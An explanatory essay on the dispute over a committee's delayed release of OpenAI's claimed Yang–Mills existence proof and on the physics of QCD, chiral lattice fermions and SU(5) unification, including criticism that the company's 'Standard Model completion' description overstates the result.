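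OpenAI also posted its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis at once, but arranged for a group of outside researchers to study and explain it. The hypothesis is about puzzles in which one must set each of n variables to "true" or "false" to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. There are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and according to the hypothesis, even the best method takes time that grows like 2^(δn), for some fixed δ > 0. Computer scientists had proved many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem has no fast algorithm", and a disproof makes those theorems useless. Anyone who relied on one had good reason to want the details immediately.

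The physics material went only to Gross's committee, which would decide when and how to publish it. Few physicists needed the proof urgently, because their calculations had worked for decades without it. That made a delay less harmful but not necessary. The Exponential Time Hypothesis also had an appointed group of experts, but everyone else could read the proof they worked on.

| Date | What happened to the Yang–Mills material | Days since the announcement |
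|---|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI announced the result while the committee held the proof | 0 |
| 28 October | The committee said it would check the claim before distributing it | 2 |
| 3 November | The committee said it hoped to release the Lean proof the following week | 8 |
| 10 November | The committee published the Lean proof of pure Yang–Mills theory and its verdict | 15 |
| 25 November | The committee published everything else it held, including the informal proofs | 30 |

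### The case for immediate release

The most prominent objection came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about joining an external advisory board, but they agreed with the company to set up an independent, unpaid group instead. AGMAI can only give advice, whereas Gross's committee had the power to decide when to publish. Witten and Jaffe, who wrote the prize description, belonged to groups that disagreed about the hold.

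AGMAI had warned against this kind of arrangement the day before OpenAI's announcement. According to ITHome, it saw no need to give selected people early access. It thought a company that did so would borrow the prestige of the researchers it chose, and would risk unequal access, biased selection and needless delay. It wanted AI companies to post their results on a preprint server, with the formal proofs and an explanation of how they had chosen the problems. It also wanted them to provide money and other support for people trying to understand the results.

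Within a day of the announcement, AGMAI asked OpenAI to publish both the written proof and the Lean version immediately. It pointed out that the existence of Yang–Mills theory was an important problem in both mathematics and physics. In the passage that theHigherGeometer circulated, it expressed respect for the scientists involved but insisted that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was delaying release until the Lean version was complete. The company now said that it was, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason to wait.

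That was a good answer to OpenAI's reason for the delay. There was still a scientific reason to check the proof further, since the committee later found OpenAI's theorem slightly too weak, but it was much less clear why this had to be done in private.

Most of the researchers in ITHome's article liked that OpenAI had consulted outsiders, but they argued that a company that announces a result should let everyone examine the evidence. Constantin Kogler, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, preferred three results at a time to the hundreds OpenAI had released earlier in October, but he saw no sense in letting only a few famous scientists look first.

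Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, particularly disliked the company's role in choosing the experts. He thought the big laboratories already had enough power without also deciding who could take part. He first suggested a proper selection process, but admitted that it would probably pick leading academics anyway. He then asked why OpenAI could not publish the proof and appoint a group to explain it at the same time. This proposal is better because it gives everyone access without requiring a perfectly fair way of choosing five people.

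Hassett also saw practical benefits in openness. Several teams could work on a result at once, and researchers who needed the new methods could start using them sooner. For example, someone working on the mass gap might have wanted the model's estimates at short distances before the committee had finished checking the definitions. Mistakes in the definitions would not necessarily have made those estimates less useful.

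The hold was especially awkward for Sussman and Alpöge. They could keep working on a problem that OpenAI might already have solved, or stop because of a claim they could not check. The longer the hold lasted, the harder it would be to show that a similar idea in later work was independent.

Other researchers doubted that a different release plan would solve much. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, thought every option would upset somebody, so the aim should be to find the least controversial one. Xiaoyu He, of Georgia Tech, thought OpenAI was making a show of being responsible while avoiding the main problem, which was that AI was quickly solving fundamental problems without human contributions and producing proofs that people could hardly read or check. Immediate release would have let more people try to read the 1,147 pages, though it would not have made them clearer.

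### The committee's defence

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues acknowledged "good arguments on both sides". They defended withholding the proof, arguing that they should follow a policy they could apply to anyone and that they had a responsibility to check an important, unsolicited claim before spreading it. They also thought the faults they had found showed that checking first was worthwhile.

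A scientist who receives a surprising proof from a stranger would normally read it before sending it to colleagues. If Gross's committee had put OpenAI's files online before checking them, many people, possibly including journalists, would have wrongly assumed that a Nobel laureate had approved them.

But OpenAI had already made the claim public, and withheld only the evidence readers needed to judge it for themselves. Checking first works much better if the claimant also stays quiet. If OpenAI had waited until 10 November to announce the Yang–Mills result, readers would have received the claim, the Lean proof and the committee's verdict together, but the company would have risked another group announcing a proof first. Instead it got the publicity on 26 October, while its critics had to wait more than two weeks for anything to examine.

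The committee could also have avoided giving a false impression of approval by labelling the files clearly. It did this on 25 November, when it marked each remaining item as unassessed and included the problems it already knew about. Some people will ignore such a label, but they can ignore a careful verdict too, and releasing labelled files at least lets experts start work.

The faults support checking the proof more than they support keeping it secret. If OpenAI had posted everything on 26 October, Lean users would probably have confirmed within days that the code compiled, and some news reports would have called the result verified. Someone might then have noticed that the theorem was slightly too weak, and other reports would have called the proof flawed. After a few confusing weeks, somebody would have written stronger tests and found that the construction passed. The hold prevented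 this confusion and saved the first outside readers of the Lean proof from each having to discover the same weakness.

These benefits are real, but most of them come from having a competent group prepare a report, which it could do while other people had the files. The missing credit is perhaps the best reason for a short delay, because a later correction reaches fewer readers than the original manuscript. But the uncredited researchers are often best able to identify their own ideas, and they can't do that if the manuscript is private.

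OpenAI's mass release of 6 October shows the risk of releasing work without a thorough check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts about progress on 372 mathematics problems, then withdrew three of them for errors. A review before release might have caught those errors. But OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts in less than a day, and readers had access to the other 719 in the meantime.

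A hold like the committee's would also be very hard to apply to a release of that size. A committee that spent 15 days on each problem would need about 15 years for all 372. Many of those problems would take less time than Yang–Mills theory, and several committees could work at once. Still, a policy for "anyone" has to cover companies that produce results much faster than experts can read them. Reviewers would have to choose which results to check first, and it would make little sense to withhold the rest in the meantime.

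### The comparison with arXiv

Douglas and colleagues compared their hold with the practice of arXiv, the website where physicists and mathematicians post papers before journals publish them. arXiv's moderators look at submissions before they appear, which can take a few days. The committee argued that its questions were harder and needed more time.

arXiv's moderators check whether a submission looks like genuine research and belongs in the category its author chose, but not whether its main theorem is true. A wrong proof can therefore appear on arXiv, and other researchers can then explain the mistake. The delay for moderation is short because the moderators' job is limited, so we can't infer much from it about how long a full review should take.

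An author who submits to arXiv keeps control of the paper and can post it on a personal website if moderation takes too long. OpenAI could presumably have posted its proof too, but it had left the decision to the committee, so other researchers had nobody else to ask for it.

Most authors also don't announce their result to the press before they submit it. A paper that waits three days in a moderator's queue causes no public argument if outsiders don't know about it. The Yang–Mills proof had already been in the news for 15 days when the committee released the Lean version.

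The conditions for ending the delay also differed. In their 3 November statement, Douglas and colleagues said they would release the Lean proof "once this validation is done". They did not say what they would do if the proof failed. If reviewers publish only proofs that pass, the public may never see a company's failures. A fixed deadline avoids this because the material comes out whatever the reviewers find.

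So the comparison supports only the claim that researchers already accept a brief delay before a paper appears. It does not justify withholding the evidence for a public claim until a small group has checked it.

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a closer precedent. He announced it in June 1993, and the journal's editor sent the manuscript to six referees without making it public. One of them, Nicholas Katz, asked a question that led Wiles to discover a serious gap. Wiles confirmed the problem in December but still kept the manuscript private. He and Richard Taylor repaired the argument the following September and released the finished papers in October 1994, 16 months after the announcement.

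Mathematicians had therefore tolerated a much longer hold on a proof at least as famous. But Wiles had spent years on the problem, and he used the delay to repair his own work. He could answer the referees' questions, and his reputation would suffer if the proof failed. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a long-standing norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It warns that someone can now get a proof from an AI model without doing any of these. OpenAI's Lean version was already complete, so the Yang–Mills hold did not protect an author's chance to finish a proof.

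Grigori Perelman, by contrast, made his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the Clay problems, public before it had been checked. He posted the first of three papers on arXiv in November 2002, without a press campaign. Several groups worked through his terse arguments in public and had written detailed accounts by 2006. In the meantime, anyone who doubted a step could look at the original. The Clay Mathematics Institute also waits at least two years after publication before considering a solution for a prize, which gives other mathematicians time to find mistakes. Gross's committee could similarly have let the proof be published before giving its verdict.

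### The change of 25 November

By 25 November, the committee had come to believe from experience that a check before release was valuable. Douglas and colleagues still thought that a group like theirs should hold material for "a short, fixed period" and then publish it with an account of what it established. But they had also decided that such a policy "should not be set by the group that applies it". They asked for an open discussion among physicists, preferably organised by a professional society, and promised that they would not delay any release before that discussion took place.

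The committee gave up the power to delay future material, including any that OpenAI sends later, even though it thought delays could be useful. This was more than a concession to impatient critics, since the committee could have released the files and said only that it no longer needed them to be private. If the members had waited for a society to act before changing their own practice, a temporary hold might have lasted a very long time.

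The committee changed its mind about who should decide, which had been one of Karch's main complaints, but it did not accept AGMAI's view that everyone should have the same access from the start. A society could still approve private review, and the same dispute would then arise again under better rules.

Before AGMAI published its general recommendations on 29 September, it had already asked the mathematical community how AI companies should release their results, and it received more than 600 replies. The survey covered a case in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details, which is close to what happened with Yang–Mills theory a month later. AGMAI reported that a clear plurality of respondents supported its recommendations, but a plurality can be less than half, and people who answer such a survey may have stronger opinions than their colleagues. Even so, the survey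 was a much wider consultation than a discussion among five reviewers.

Douglas and colleagues did not mention that survey in their statement. They referred to a discussion "within the physics community", but AGMAI had objected partly because the existence of Yang–Mills theory is also a mathematical problem. If only physicists write the policy, mathematicians will have good reason to reject it. The discussion could be organised by the American Physical Society with a mathematical society, or by the International Association of Mathematical Physics, whose members come from both fields.

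Whoever writes the policy should first decide whether a claimant may announce a result during the hold. Allowing it would recreate the problem of 26 October. The claimant could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the proof to protect its priority, and announce the result when everyone receives the files. If the claimant announces the result early, the reviewers should release the material immediately.

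The policy also needs a deadline that reviewers can't extend just because they are busy. A two-week limit that began on 26 October would have ended on 9 November, one day before the committee published the Lean proof, so the committee came close to meeting a reasonable limit for that part of the material. The informal proof would have come out 16 days earlier than it did, without a finished assessment, but readers could have compared it with the Lean code from the beginning. A longer limit would make sense only if reviewers could describe work they would do in the extra time that they could not do in public.

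It is harder to settle who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged that every release plan had disadvantages. AGMAI addressed its request for immediate release to OpenAI. In describing its role, AGMAI says that a company remains responsible for its decisions even when it takes outside advice. By that reasoning, OpenAI remained responsible for announcing the result after asking others to control the evidence, even if Gross's committee chose the release date.

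The new policy had a visible effect on the day it began. Before midnight UTC on 25 November, theHigherGeometer was circulating an attack on OpenAI's Standard Model claim by someone who had looked through the newly released files and could now point to specific things missing from the construction.

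## The claims released on 25 November without an assessment

The 25 November release contained what Douglas and colleagues call "the various Lean proofs and the informal proofs", with notes on the problems they already knew about. Those notes are worth reading before opening any of the files.

The material supports three claims, which need increasingly complicated matter.

| Claim | Forces | Matter | Position on 25 November |
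|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists | Any compact simple group | None | Lean proof already checked, informal proof unassessed |
| QCD exists | SU(3), with 8 force carriers | Quarks, whose left- and right-handed versions feel the same strong force | Unassessed |
| A completion of the Standard Model exists | SU(5), with 24 force carriers | Particles whose left- and right-handed versions feel different forces | Unassessed |

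An unassessed informal proof needs much more checking than an unassessed Lean proof, because somebody has to check every step as well as the meaning of the theorem. For QCD and the completion, a good first step is therefore to find the final formal theorem and compare its list of fields with OpenAI's description. The Lean code may cover only part of the claim, as it did for some of OpenAI's October mathematics papers.

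### What quarks add

A proton contains two up quarks and a down quark, whose masses add up to about 9 MeV, or 1 percent of the proton's 938 MeV. Antipov points out that gluons play a major part in producing the remainder, although they have no rest mass. But pure Yang–Mills theory has no protons, so physicists need QCD to describe them.

Quarks also weaken asymptotic freedom. With n types of quark, the coefficient that controls how fast the force weakens becomes

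b₀ = (11N − 2n)/(48π²).

For SU(3), 11N is 33, so the theory is asymptotically free with at most 16 types of quark. The six known types reduce 33 to 21. If we ignore their masses, g² at μ/Λ = 1,000 is about 1.63, compared with 1.04 in pure Yang–Mills theory. The continuum limit still looks reasonable, but the force falls to zero more slowly as the grid gets finer.

One can carry out the average over the quark fields exactly. For each type of quark, the result multiplies the weight of a gauge configuration by det(D + m), where m is the quark's mass and D is a huge matrix that describes how a quark moves through that configuration. In the continuum formula, the eigenvalues of D come in pairs iλ and −iλ (or are zero). Each pair contributes

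(m + iλ)(m − iλ) = m² + λ²,

which is positive. The new weights are therefore still positive and one can treat them as probabilities.

Wilson's formula adds up separate contributions from small squares, which makes it fairly easy to divide the grid into blocks. But the determinant depends on all the links at once, and its logarithm is a sum over closed loops of every length. Long loops contribute little if the quarks are heavy, but if the quarks are light, distant parts of the grid affect each other directly.

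An author can avoid this by keeping the quark fields in the formula and averaging them over blocks along with the gauge field. Quark fields are in one way easier to control than gauge fields, because they anticommute. Swapping two of them changes the sign of their product, so the square of any one component is zero, and they can't produce the regions of very large values that made Balaban's work so difficult.

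A proof for QCD can therefore reuse much of a proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, but the formal statement needs new tests. If it required only an interacting quantum field theory that contains an SU(3) gauge field and some fermions (the class of particles that includes quarks and electrons), one could satisfy it by adding free fermions to the pure Yang–Mills theory that OpenAI's model has already constructed. The combination would satisfy the axioms, and it would count as interacting because the gauge field interacts with itself. But it would not be QCD, because the fermions would not interact with the gauge field.

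To exclude this example, a reviewer could check the correlation between Tr F² and a field built from two quark fields, minus the product of their averages. This difference is exactly zero if the quarks don't interact with the gauge field, but nonzero in QCD with massive quarks. The statement should also specify how many types of quark it covers and which masses it allows, since a theorem for one very heavy quark would have little bearing on protons.

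### Why left-handed particles are hard to put on a grid

A massless particle is left-handed if its spin points opposite to its direction of motion, and right-handed if the two point the same way. The strong force acts the same way on both kinds of particle, but W bosons, which are carriers of the weak force, interact only with left-handed quarks and electrons. A theory in which a force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles is called a chiral gauge theory.

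Particles with only one handedness are difficult to put on a grid. Take a fermion field ψ in one dimension. On a grid with spacing a, its slope at x is roughly

[ψ(x + a) − ψ(x − a)]/(2a).

For a wave with momentum p, the exact slope is ip times the wave, while the grid formula gives i·sin(pa)/a times the wave, where a is the grid spacing. The two agree when p is small. But sin(pa) is also zero at p = π/a, where the wave flips sign from each grid point to the next. The formula compares points two steps apart, where this wave has the same value, so it gives a slope of zero. That wave behaves like an extra particle with almost no energy. The extra particle has the opposite handedness because sin(pa) falls as p increases near π/a, whereas it rises near p = 0.

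In four dimensions, a wave can be smooth or zigzag along each direction, so one fermion becomes 2⁴ = 16, eight left-handed and eight right-handed. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that, under broad conditions, no local grid formula avoids this doubling while keeping the usual symmetry between waves of each handedness.

For QCD, Wilson found a practical solution. He added a term proportional to (1 − cos(pa))/a, which is zero at p = 0 but 2/a at p = π/a. The extra particles therefore become infinitely heavy as the grid spacing a goes to zero, and they drop out of the theory.

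A mass mixes left- and right-handed particles, which is harmless in QCD because both carry the same strong charge. In the weak theory their charges differ, so Wilson's term would break the gauge symmetry. That would be a serious problem because Balaban's method relied on this symmetry to forbid terms that grow fourfold at each averaging step.

Overlap fermions, developed by Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger, let a theorist keep only the left-handed particles. According to Newsroom America, one problem, how to choose a phase, still remained open for the full Standard Model for more than 25 years.

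If we keep only one handedness, we can calculate the size of the determinant, but the construction doesn't fix its phase factor e^(iθ) for each gauge configuration. Someone has to choose θ so that it varies smoothly with the links, depends on them locally, and stays the same under gauge transformations.

For some collections of particles, no such choice exists because the quantum theory breaks the gauge symmetry, which physicists call an anomaly. Each particle contributes a number to the anomaly, and a theory is consistent only if these numbers add up to zero. The known particles satisfy this condition, but proving that a suitable phase exists on the grid takes much more work than adding up the numbers.

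The phase also makes it harder to prove bounds. If 1,000 configurations each have weight 1, their total is 1,000. If they also have random phases, the size of the total is typically about 32, the square root of 1,000. A correlation function has this total in its denominator, so an upper limit on the size of each term is no longer enough. The author must also show that the cancellations don't make the total vanish.

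Nathaniel Craig proposed a solution to the phase problem in an October preprint, which he wrote with help from GPT-6 Astra. He describes the preprint in OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*. His proposal is separate from the committee's files. It offers a candidate definition of the Standard Model on a grid, whereas the internal model's claims concern theories in continuous spacetime.

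### What SU(5) unifies

The Standard Model uses three gauge groups. SU(3) gives the strong force and has 8 carriers. SU(2), with 3 carriers, and U(1), with 1, together give the weak and electromagnetic forces. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow showed that all three groups fit inside SU(5), which has 24 carriers. In a theory based on SU(5), the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces would be a single force at very short distances. Physicists call this kind of theory a grand unified theory, or GUT.

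The particles also fit neatly into SU(5). One family of quarks and leptons has 15 members if we list each right-handed particle as its left-handed antiparticle. SU(5) puts them into a group of five and a group of ten. The group of five contains the three colours of anti-down quark, the electron and the neutrino.

SU(5) explains why the down quark's charge is exactly a third of the electron's, which otherwise looks like a coincidence. Electric charge is one of the 24 directions of SU(5), and for each direction the charges in a complete group must add up to zero. If q is the charge of the anti-down quark, then 3q − 1 + 0 = 0, so q = 1/3. The down quark has the opposite charge, −1/3, as experiments show. The anomalies also cancel, since the group of five contributes −1 and the group of ten contributes +1.

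SU(5) is attractive for an existence proof because it removes one of the obstacles to a continuum limit. The U(1) force of the Standard Model gets stronger at short distances, but in SU(5) it becomes part of a larger force that gets weaker. For SU(5), 11N is 55, and three families of quarks and leptons subtract 12. This leaves 43, which is well above zero, so the theory is asymptotically free.

### What a completion has to include

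At the distances experiments can reach, the forces in the Standard Model look nothing like a single force, so a completion based on SU(5) also has to explain how they became different. Georgi and Glashow did this in two stages, using Higgs fields.

The first Higgs field has 24 components, which can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix. Suppose that in the vacuum it takes a value proportional to the diagonal matrix with entries 2, 2, 2, −3, −3. Turns that mix only the first three directions, or only the last two, leave this matrix unchanged. They give SU(3) and SU(2), and turns generated by the matrix itself give U(1). The other 12 carriers of SU(5) mix the two sets of directions, so they change the matrix and acquire a large mass.

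That mass has to be enormous because the 12 extra carriers can turn quarks into leptons, which makes protons decay. The proton's lifetime grows with the fourth power of the mass, so carriers ten times lighter would make protons decay 10,000 times faster. The simplest SU(5) theory predicted lifetimes of up to about 10³¹ years. Physicists at the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan have looked for the main predicted decay and found that the lifetime must exceed 10³⁴ years. This rules out the simplest version as a description of nature, even with its Higgs fields, but a more complicated version might survive.

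Another Higgs field separates electromagnetism from the weak force. It gives the W and Z bosons their masses of about 80 and 91 GeV, leaves the photon massless, and produces the Higgs boson discovered in 2012. It also gives mass to quarks and electrons, which need symmetry breaking to have mass because SU(5) forbids ordinary mass terms for the groups of five and ten.

A theorem about a completion would have to cover all this and then compare the completion with the Standard Model at accessible distances. One could require the completion to reproduce the standard predictions for particle collisions to within a stated error. This condition is much harder to write than a list of axioms, because the Standard Model has no rigorous definition to compare with.

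The Higgs fields are also among the hardest parts to construct, because they interact with themselves. They hardly affect the SU(5) force, since the usual two reduce the 43 above only to 40. Aizenman and Duminil-Copin proved that without a gauge force, a scalar field's self-interaction disappears in the continuum limit. A gauge force changes the calculation, so their theorem doesn't settle whether this happens in SU(5). But in most gauge theories with scalar fields, the self-interaction still grows at short distances, and only special choices of particles and couplings avoid this.

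Leaving out the Higgs fields therefore makes the problem much easier. The remaining theory is asymptotically free, like pure Yang–Mills theory, but its chiral particles still present all the difficulties of doubling and phases.

### Does OpenAI's SU(5) theory describe the Standard Model?

On 25 November, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a critic who had found that the SU(5) construction contains "no Higgs field" and nothing about symmetry breaking at either stage. The critic concluded that the construction "definitely has nothing to do with the Standard Model" and called OpenAI's description "simply fraudulent". According to the same passage, even working out the construction's properties is a problem.

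The objection about the Higgs field would hold even if Lean accepted every line of the proof, because the theorem would still concern a theory in which all 24 force carriers are alike. A reader can check the objection quickly by looking for a Higgs field in the definition of the theory, which would have to include one.

OpenAI might have a defence if the symmetry breaks without a Higgs field. Strong forces can break a symmetry by binding fermions into pairs that fill the vacuum. If the Standard Model had no Higgs field, the strong force would still give the W boson a mass of about 30 MeV. In 1973 Gross and Wilczek thought that symmetry breaking in asymptotically free theories would probably arise in a similar way.

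But a theorem that the SU(5) theory exists would not show that its symmetry breaks in the right way. The 30 MeV from the strong force is already more than 2,000 times too small for the real W boson. With SU(5) alone, the force would more likely become strong at long distances, and it might confine everything that carries its charge, including the electron, which is not confined in the Standard Model. In 1980 Savas Dimopoulos, Stuart Raby and Leonard Susskind argued that an SU(5) theory with one family could confine in this way and leave a massless composite particle. To claim a completion, OpenAI would need to prove that this doesn't happen, or add the fields that prevent it.

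The critic slightly overstates the case in saying that the construction has "nothing" to do with the Standard Model. If it uses Georgi and Glashow's particles, it has the right quarks, leptons and forces for a unified theory at distances so short that even the masses of the 12 extra force carriers hardly matter. But it doesn't connect that theory to the distances at which anyone has tested the Standard Model. A larger theory needs that connection to be a completion, so OpenAI's description is wrong even on this more generous reading.

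"Fraudulent" is a stronger accusation because it means OpenAI intended to deceive. The missing Higgs field doesn't prove that. Someone at the company may have used "completion" loosely for any well-defined theory that contains the right forces and fermions. Still, most readers could not have known this from the announcement, and for 30 days they had no files to check.

The description had spread by then. OpenAI had used the phrase "completions of the Standard Model" in the heading of its announcement, next to QCD, without mentioning SU(5). The next day, DoNews reported that OpenAI's model had produced a grand unified theory that could describe the Standard Model at extremely small scales. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics repeated OpenAI's phrase when it described the committee's task.

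A more accurate heading would have been "Existence of QCD and of an SU(5) gauge theory with chiral fermions". If the formal theorem supports that claim, it would be a major result even without any mention of the Standard Model. Physicists had struggled for decades just to define gauge theories with chiral fermions on a grid, and a proof that one exists in continuous spacetime would go much further.

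### Submissions, experts and meetings

Douglas and colleagues said their assessments of the released files would follow as soon as they were ready. They had also received several submissions on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory from other researchers, which they would review as time allowed.

QCD would be a sensible claim to assess next. The committee has already checked the theory of its force fields, so it can concentrate on the quarks and reuse some of its tests. The SU(5) proof will take longer to assess, but the committee could describe it before then by listing the theory's fields and stating in a paragraph whether the theorem covers symmetry breaking.

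The experts whom the committee plans to recruit should include someone who has worked on lattice theories with left-handed particles, to review the SU(5) material. Jaffe's experience with rigorous field theory will help with the estimates, but the choice of phase is a specialised subject with its own literature. The lattice expert could also check whether OpenAI's model properly credited Narayanan, Neuberger and others.

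The committee also plans meetings, first for an extended group and eventually for the wider community. The Kavli Institute already accepts proposals for rapid-response workshops, which would suit this work. Opening the first meeting to the people who wrote the other submissions would be useful, because they know the problem well and could compare their constructions with OpenAI's.
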